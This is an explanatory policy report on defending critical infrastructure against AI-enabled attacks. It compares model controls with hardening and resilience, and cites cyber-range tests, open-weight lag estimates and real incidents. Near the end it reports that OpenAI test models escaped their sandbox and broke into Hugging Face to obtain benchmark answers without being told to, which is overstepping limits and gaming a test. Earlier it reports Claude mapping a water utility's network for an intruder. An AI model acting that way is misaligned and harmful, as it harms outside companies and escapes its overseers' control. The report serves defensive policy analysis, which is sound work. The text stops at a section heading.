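# Containing advanced AI by protecting critical systems and coordinating between states

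## What does containment mean when the AI itself is not controlled?

An artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm only by reaching a computer network, a machine, a stock of dangerous material, or a person who will act for it. A government that cannot control the AI can still guard these targets. This is one of several approaches to AI called containment. It assumes that some dangerous AI will exist beyond a government's control, whether run by a rival state, a criminal gang or nobody. It aims to limit the damage by making likely targets harder to break into and quicker to recover, and by having states warn and help one another.

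### Four uses of the word

The oldest sense of containment is political, and its target is a country. From the late 1940s, the United States followed a policy of containment toward the Soviet Union, trying to stop Soviet power from spreading without going to war to roll it back. The present-day parallel in AI policy is the effort to keep advanced chips out of China. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, uses the word to describe US rules that bar the export of Nvidia's best AI chips and restrict sales of the machines that make them.

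AI researchers more often use "containment" to mean confining a model. They run the model in a "sandbox", an environment with no connection to the internet or other machines, and study it there. The AI box, an old thought experiment, is about whether a human guard could keep a very clever system inside if it could talk to the guard.

A looser form of confinement lets the AI do useful work but limits its connections. A water company might let a model read its pump records and draft maintenance schedules, but not send commands to the pumps. This helps only with AI the company has installed itself, not with AI run by others.

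The remaining sense of containment is defending the AI's targets while leaving the AI itself alone. Nouri wants the United States to add such defenses as a third part of its strategy, alongside chip denial and the safeguards that developers build into their models. The proposal is mostly for defensive AI, such as software that learns a power grid's normal readings and flags odd voltages, or software that checks every order at a DNA-synthesis laboratory against a database of pathogen fragments and halts production on a match. People can also be targets, and a rule that several officials must approve a dangerous action protects each of them, since an attacker would have to deceive them all. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, hypothesize that well-chosen safeguards could hold even against a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

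*Containment at the source* means acting on the AI, or on whoever builds and runs it, by measures such as denying chips, sealing a model in a sandbox or limiting its connections. *Containment at the target* means defending the systems, materials and people that an AI would have to reach. The rest of this report covers containment at the target, combined with coordination between states.

Restricting AI and protecting its potential targets can overlap. A utility that limits its own AI's connections is also protecting its pumps. Differential access, which means giving defenders a powerful model before the public or instead of it, restricts the model in order to strengthen the targets. AI security institutes, which are government bodies, test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and their findings also help defenders decide what to prepare for.

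### Three sources of danger

The attacker might be a hostile state or a criminal or terrorist group. In either case the danger is *misuse*, in which people do the harm with an AI as their tool. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) quotes the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together with ransomware groups, the gangs that lock up a victim's files and demand payment, as critical threats to American networks and infrastructure.

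An AI could also attack without any person directing it. *Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. A *rogue AI* is one that acts on its own outside anyone's control. Rogue AI attacks on infrastructure are still hypothetical. According to *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos, the company's investigators had not seen autonomous AI compromise and disrupt industrial systems in real attacks. They had seen people attack a water utility with AI doing most of the technical work.

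### An attack on a city's water supply

Water is part of a country's *critical infrastructure*, the services a society cannot do without, which also include power, health care, finance, transport and communications. A water utility typically runs two sorts of computers. Office machines handle email, billing and staff records, while *operational technology* runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Programmable logic controllers do much of that second job. They are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off according to a stored program.

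An attacker using AI against a utility has to obtain a model, use it to get into the utility's network, move from there to the control system, and then change something physical. Two real incidents together cover these stages, though neither includes all four.

An example of the early stages comes from Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations, including the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, and Dragos analyzed more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

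**The model.** The intruder used commercial models. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured reports in Spanish. Containment at the source happens at this stage. A company whose model runs on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. This is possible for most *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, because their makers usually keep them in-house. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and after that nobody can recall the model or supervise its use. The models used in Monterrey were supervised, but this did not prevent the intrusion.

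The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to map it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that links a plant's equipment to the office network and lets staff monitor and control that equipment through a web page. Dragos saw no sign that the intruder knew much about industrial equipment or had set out to attack any, but Claude supplied the knowledge. It identified the gateway as a likely way into the water system within hours of gaining access to the office network, a job that takes a human intruder considerably longer. The main tool, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, used only publicly known techniques.

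Containment at the target begins with the logins on office computers, monitoring that can detect one computer probing all the others, and whatever separates the office network from the plant.

**The control system.** A single password protected the gateway. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and guesses based on the victim, and tried them automatically in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder entered the operational technology. The defense succeeded, but only that password stood between the office network and a route toward the plant. Dragos concluded that utilities can no longer rely on prevention alone and must also be able to detect and respond to intruders inside the plant's network.

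**The physical effect.** Evidence for the last stage comes from the United States, where a wave of attacks on water utilities began in late July 2026. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the federal police and the environmental regulator, reports that the attackers did not have to go through the office network, because some utilities had left their controllers directly reachable from the internet. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, and operators could no longer see what their equipment was doing or, in some cases, make it work. Some utilities reported a loss of pressure, and others reported flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes.

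The attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota alone (CBS News, *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, 2026), but the harm was modest. Officials had no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, an article from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Some utilities took their systems offline and ran them by hand, and some told customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026).

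Most of the advice in the FBI and EPA alert concerns either *hardening* or *resilience*. Hardening means changing a system so that it is more difficult to break into or damage. For a water utility, that involves taking controllers off the public internet, setting strong passwords, allowing each controller to communicate only with a short list of known devices, and turning the key switch that some controllers have to its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. The extreme version is an *air gap*, which physically separates a computer or network from all outside networks. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or recover quickly, after a successful attack. To improve it, the agencies told utilities to practice running their plants manually, test their backups, and check a backup for malicious code before restoring it. The harm the July attacks did to a given utility depended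 partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation.

*Sensitive systems* are those whose compromise could cause mass harm or cripple a state, such as power grids, military command networks, classified networks and payment systems. The term is narrower than *critical infrastructure*, which includes a single town's water pumps even though their failure does not threaten the country. Water systems can become sensitive if enough utilities fail together. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky compare the possible effect of a broad attack on water to a public health crisis affecting the entire population.

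### The same defenses against different attackers

The FBI and EPA did not say who was behind the July attacks, and their alert did not mention AI, but a utility could follow the advice anyway. Three weeks later, NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned with other agencies that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to prepare attacks on Siemens controllers. The agencies recommended installing security patches, isolating controllers from the internet, restricting access, monitoring for unusual activity and coordinating the response, most of which was already on the July list.

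Security specialists told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that AI has cut the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses in these systems, but has not fundamentally changed how they break in. Removing a weakness therefore protects against anyone who would have used it. For example, if a controller has no connection to the public internet, an Iranian intelligence unit, an extortion gang and a rogue AI are all unable to attack it by that route.

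This is truer of the kind of defense needed than of the amount. Defenses that stop a gang looking for easy money may not stop a state willing to work for a year to get past them, so a defender has to assume something about how capable and patient the attacker will be. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, judged that the summer's attacks had been months in the making. In the Siemens case, according to The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, the agencies thought the hackers were probably studying their targets so they could cause damage later. Attackers also change targets. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, reported in December that CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group behind earlier attacks on American water utilities, had moved on from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging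 the ones that plants use for safety. A utility that had protected only its monitoring computers would then have had to protect its safety computers too.

That campaign covered Britain as well as the United States, and there had been an earlier sign that the two countries shared an attacker. In August Sabin relayed a report in the *Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, at around the time the American water attacks began. One industrial-security specialist had "medium confidence" that the same attacker was responsible for both. When one group attacks utilities in two countries, a warning from the first country is very useful to the second, and this is the plainest reason for states to coordinate when defending targets.

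The other reason is *attribution*, which means establishing who or what carried out an attack. An engineer can restore water pressure without it, but a government needs it to decide sensibly whether to retaliate, make arrests or ask a rival for help. *Infinite Potential*, from the research organization RAND, describes an exercise in which players had to advise the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players' preferred responses depended heavily on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and those responses were incompatible with one another.

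## Why defend the targets and not only control the models?

The case for defending the targets as well as controlling the models rests on three claims: capable models spread beyond the companies that first build them, no government has authority over every developer, and a hardened target resists anyone who would have used the old weakness, whichever model they run. If all three are true, controls will sooner or later fail for some dangerous model, and the damage will then depend on how well the targets are defended. A government might still reasonably start with the models. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a safeguard inside one model protects every target at once, whereas water utilities, hospitals and power companies number in the thousands and many have little money for security.

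Hardening works this way for software flaws as well as for exposed water controllers. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its staff used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Once Firefox's developers fix the flaw it exploits, the page stops working for every attacker, even one with a far better model. But a better model may find another flaw, so the repairs have to continue as long as models improve.

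### How models spread

The simplest way a developer can lose control of a model is by publishing its parameters, or weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. A spy or disgruntled employee who steals a closed model's weights can do the same and use the model without the developer's monitoring, though nobody else gets it unless the thief passes it on.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends another company's stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability at much lower cost. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*,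 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone can use whatever abilities those models gain from American ones.

Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies could slow the spread considerably by catching distillers among their customers if the official is right, but less if the other two are.

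The American government can pressure these developers, but it cannot govern them. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. It has no such power over Moonshot, which is in Beijing, or Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The spread of open-weight models matters to today's defenders because these models trail the frontier closely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates the lag at about three months. He took the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and found when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot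 published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag twice as long for cybersecurity alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

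Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from what their indexes measure. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. That is close to Raschka's figure and much shorter than Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity, which suggests that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. The estimates also cover different models, since Barry's predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use. As he points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

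The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, which would inflate the scores of models that are weaker on unfamiliar problems.

In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability directly. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model did about as well on simulated company networks as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model Anthropic released in June. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, a gap of about five months. In July, the institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it judged that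 the July estimate still broadly held. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the test was a fair comparison of the two models but a poor guide to how either would do against an alert company.

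For someone defending a power grid, four to seven months is a better planning figure than Raschka's three, because it measures the ability that threatens the grid. Both figures support the claim that capable models spread, and the difference affects only how much warning defenders get. Martin also cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

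### What Moonshot took out of Kimi

A developer might publish a model but hold back its dangerous abilities. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced the result in its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes what the company did. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising with more post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. The engineers traced the increase to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks. They removed both from the version meant for release and kept the ordinary programming work.

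They then compared versions trained with and without that material. Each version had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. It received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, with the usual protections switched on. It passed only if it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

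The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds about four times in five. The previous model, Kimi K3, had a success rate of 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training had therefore added 57.5 percentage points, and the removal reversed about a sixth of that gain. Kimi K3 also scored only 32.2% in British and American government tests in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

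The small effect suggests that a model good at programming will be fairly good at hacking even if nobody tries to teach it to hack. A developer could remove more, but perhaps only by making the model worse at the work its customers want. Moonshot's safeguards did not compensate for this. Kimi refused none of the hacking tasks in the British tests, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it.

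According to Maier, Moonshot defended the release by arguing that the model was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months, so it did not extend what attackers could already do. Moonshot also argued that defenders could use it, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. This second argument matters when comparing model controls with defending targets, because a utility's security contractor can download Kimi as easily as a criminal can.

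### The case for controlling the models

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out a detailed plan for control. They expect the great powers to restrain one another through threats of sabotage, and they propose nonproliferation to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Their precedent is how governments control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by restricting the ingredients. Even rival states have reason to cooperate, since none wants terrorists to have an AI that can design a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

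Their plan begins with chips, which they compare to uranium. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories of high-end AI chips and require features that reveal a chip's location, so they could notice missing chips and stop smugglers. The plan also calls for much better protection of model weights against theft by outsiders and by a developer's own staff. Companies would be given incentives to build safeguards into their models and services to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

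Controlling the models has important advantages over hardening the targets. It involves only a few companies and supply chains, whereas hardening has to reach every town. It also covers dangers for which hardening is slow or incomplete. A utility can put a better password on its control system in an afternoon, but no one can protect a whole population against a new virus that quickly.

Efforts to control the models have had mixed results so far. Chip controls did not keep a Chinese developer from coming within about five months of the frontier in hacking, though the lag might have been shorter without them. They also do little against a single intruder who can carry out an attack for $42 on rented machines. They should matter more for training the next generation of models and for running thousands of attacks at once. Safeguards did not keep the intruder in Monterrey from using closed commercial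 models, even though the companies that provide them monitor their customers. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location features to chips a solvable technical problem, but they call enforcing export controls, countering insiders and coordinating between countries "wicked" problems, which have no final solution and need constant attention.

According to the argument from time, even temporary controls on a model can help. Suppose a company develops a model that is much better at finding software flaws and withholds it from the public for five months, but lets the makers of important software use it on their own products, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. By the time a comparable open-weight model appears, attackers will find fewer flaws to exploit. If the company had released the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day, and defenders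 would have needed longer because they must write a repair, test it and persuade people to install it. On this view, restricting a model is a way of defending the targets. AISI similarly says the lag between closed and open-weight models gives "advance notice" of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections.

How useful the notice is depends on the target. A browser maker can release a fix within days. A small utility whose pump controllers are too old to fix may have to wait for next year's budget, so its defenses might not change at all during a five-month delay.

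Lambert, who studies open models, doubts that the delay mattered much even for software companies. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. In early October Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that its weights had been public for over a month with little sign of any great change. If Mythos itself had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no collapse. By October 30, researchers had disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, and the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

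Lambert's observation fits two explanations. Mythos may never have been as dangerous as people feared, or it may have been, and defenders used the months before GLM-5.3 to fix the flaws that would have done the most harm. We cannot tell which is right from the calm of September, because nobody saw what would have happened without the restriction. The second explanation would support both the restriction and the repairs.

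### What the controls cost

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, argues that routinely restricting AI models concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and takes money and attention away from resilience. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind.

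The evidence on power is the stronger of the two. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, its software switched requests on sensitive subjects to an older, weaker model and told the user. It made the same switch for requests that looked like distillation, but without telling anyone. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible. In trying to prevent misuse, the company had given some customers worse answers without their knowledge. According to the article, the Trump administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the export controls on Anthropic's models were a safety measure or a punishment. Foreign governments could see that Washington could cut off their access at will, which gave them a reason to choose Chinese models instead.

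The Stimson Center notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps utilities and other operators defend themselves, while it was tightening control over models. The timing does not show that one caused the other. Export rules cost the government little, and canceling them would not have restored the agency's budget. The claim is more convincing about attention than about money. Officials and companies spent much of June arguing over who could use two models, while the patching system, according to the article, was already struggling to keep up with reports of known flaws.

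The Stimson Center expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos within a year. By Lambert's estimate, one appeared less than six months after the April announcement. This strengthens the center's point that restrictions are a short-term measure, and means the resilience it recommends is needed sooner than it expected.

### Resilience without racing or restricting

The Stimson Center's argument is mostly about criminals and other misusers. A RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), applies similar reasoning to rival states. It addresses the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That belief is dangerous whether or not it is true, because it gives each side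 a reason to cut corners and to attack before the other finishes.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners came to rely on nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and still respond, such as missiles on hidden submarines. This removed much of the benefit of striking first. Similarly, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave decision-makers with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

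Their reasoning also supports defending targets. If a country's power grid, communications and data centers can survive an attack by a more advanced AI, its leaders have less reason to panic when a rival pulls ahead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, similarly recommends restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. But the rideout idea fits states better than gangs or terrorists. Submarines that can survive a first strike deter a government because it would suffer the retaliation. An extortion gang that fails against one hospital tries another, and a terrorist may not care about retaliation.

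### Would governments adopt the controls?

An effective control on AI may still never become law. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND study, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about this problem in January and February 2025. The experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures meant to make AI developers reduce the risk of catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

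The panel was uncertain about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories, and it grew more doubtful about feasibility as the rounds went on. It found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what the least promising. It preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

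An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), looks much more hopeful. At least 91% of the experts considered every proposed measure technically feasible, and between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, rated outside audits before a model's release as effective. The two results are compatible, because an auditor may be able to examine a model while Congress remains unwilling to require audits.

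The RAND panel met more than a year before Mythos. The federal government has since done somewhat more than the panel expected, through the export controls and a June 2026 order to screen selected frontier models before release, but neither is the comprehensive federal action the panel had in mind. More importantly, the panel did not compare controls on developers with hardening. Its pessimism is a reason not to depend on strict controls alone, but if Congress will not regulate a few AI companies, it may be just as unwilling to impose security rules on thousands of utilities.

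### Where the two camps disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how long controls should last. Hendrycks and colleagues want a permanent system, like the one for nuclear materials. The Stimson Center would accept restrictions on an unusually dangerous model for a few months but expects them to become useless after that. The evidence on the lag supports the Stimson Center's view on hacking. It is much less informative about biology, where a delay of a few months might protect people who have no other defense.

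They also disagree about open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these models make it easier for rogue actors to obtain dangerous abilities. The Stimson Center wants the government to support them because they let poorer countries and independent researchers use and inspect advanced AI without a company's permission. Better defenses can't settle this dispute, because a release equips both attackers and defenders, but they would reduce the harm from a mistaken release.

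In other cases, controlling models and defending targets work well together. Protecting model weights from theft keeps a model from attackers without taking it away from legitimate users, so the Stimson Center's complaint about concentrated power hardly applies. A company that monitors its customers may spot someone planning an attack on a water utility, and can then close the account and warn the utility. Restricting a new model for a few months is useful if defenders can use it during that time.

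That last combination can also fail if only large technology companies receive early access. The small utilities with the oldest equipment would then be no better prepared when the open-weight version arrives, and during the delay they would have gone without a tool that could have helped them.

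## How great a threat does AI now pose to protected networks?

The best AI models can now break into a simulated company network that specialists built to be secure, without human help. The evidence about real companies is less complete, but it includes several break-ins by AI models, mostly through ordinary weaknesses. For classified government networks, there is almost no public evidence except a widely repeated remark by a senator in June 2026.

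### Britain's simulated networks

The most detailed public measurements come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks harm no one. On the AI Security Institute's ranges, the model starts each attack with an initial foothold in the network and must then get through a long sequence of obstacles on its own.

The AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. A full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It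 also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The earlier ranges each contained a weak path planted for the model to find. Zero Energy has none and follows many recommended security practices, so a model can succeed only by finding a route the builders left by accident.

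The AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

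GPT-6 Astra's median attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the staff had expected Zero Energy to withstand attacks for much longer.

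Twelve successes in twelve attempts leave little doubt that AI can get through this network, but a model might find no way through another.

### The missing defenders and the head start

As in the institute's test of Kimi, nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. The result shows that the models could find and follow a route through Zero Energy, but not that they could do so unnoticed. An alert security team would have plenty of time to notice a fifteen-hour attack, but the models could also finish one over a weekend when nobody is on duty.

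The institute did not penalize models for setting off alerts on its earlier ranges either, so a noisy attack scored as well as a quiet one. A model that had to stay hidden might be slower or fail more often. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave GPT-6 Astra 22 short challenges in network attack, software exploitation and evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once. Evading detection in a short exercise is easier than doing it for 15 hours against people who are looking for an intruder, but the score gives no reason to think that stealth is beyond these models.

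A mistake in the setup also gave GPT-6.2 Astra more access than the designers had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result hardly changes if this only saved the model a few easy steps, but if it let the model skip the hardest barrier, the network it beat was less secure than designed. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the network was not simply open, but we can't determine from them how much the error helped the newer models. Repeating the test with the error fixed would show this.

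Starting with an ordinary foothold is a smaller concession than it sounds, because attackers often get that far with a stolen password. In Monterrey, the intruder was already inside the water utility's office network when Claude began to map it.

Finally, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in the public version, where a customer would have to get past them before using the model to attack a company. But a test without safeguards is the right one for planning defenses against stolen or open-weight models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, people will be able to download something comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The AI Security Institute had cautioned that its estimate of the lag could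 not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since repeated it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model must find "zero-days", flaws that the product's maker does not yet know about, and use them to reach a set goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

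These results help in judging OpenAI's claim that both Astra models have reached "Critical", the threshold in its safety framework for the most dangerous hacking ability. As OpenAI defines it, a model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

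The institute said its results supported OpenAI's rating. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second way of qualifying for that rating, though the reservations about defenders and starting access still apply. Irregular's results are weaker evidence for the first way, because GPT-6 Astra failed most of the hard challenges and all of the Elite ones.

AI has not improved equally at finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Skeptics had objected that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That makes Mythos look less exceptional, but it should not reassure defenders, because it means that two companies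 already had models of this strength.

AI that gets better at exploiting known flaws mainly hurts organizations that are slow to install fixes. Once a software maker publishes a fix, attackers know roughly where the flaw was, and a model that can quickly turn this knowledge into a working attack lets them strike before slow organizations have installed the fix. Even organizations that install every fix immediately are threatened by AI that gets better at discovering flaws, since no fix exists yet for a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

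The gain in finding flaws has become easier to see since June. In October, researchers auditing the programming language PHP with AI models found two critical flaws (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Linux kernel developers alone had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). These counts are a poor guide to how serious each flaw was, and they cover flaws that defenders have already dealt with, but attackers can run the same kind of search.

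### The break-in at Hugging Face

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how OpenAI's models attacked a real company in July 2026 without being told to. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems built from real software flaws, and had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. The models escaped from their sandbox to the open internet and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They broke in on July 11 and reached a database that held the solutions. Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

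Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew who was responsible. It attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent and said that staff had detected and analyzed it largely with AI of their own. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

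OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face was its own. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had been told. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company plans to tighten security around its research systems and monitor its models' written reasoning more closely.

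Hugging Face, unlike Zero Energy, had defenders. They did not keep the models out, but they noticed and removed them within two days. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that got in, although it never solved Zero Energy. The unreleased model may have done the difficult part, but evidently a working company can be easier to enter than the institute's hardest range.

The episode was a limited loss of control, because OpenAI had not noticed what the models were doing and so could not stop it. But the models were still running on OpenAI's computers, and the company could have shut them down at any time. It could not do that with a rogue AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

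### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

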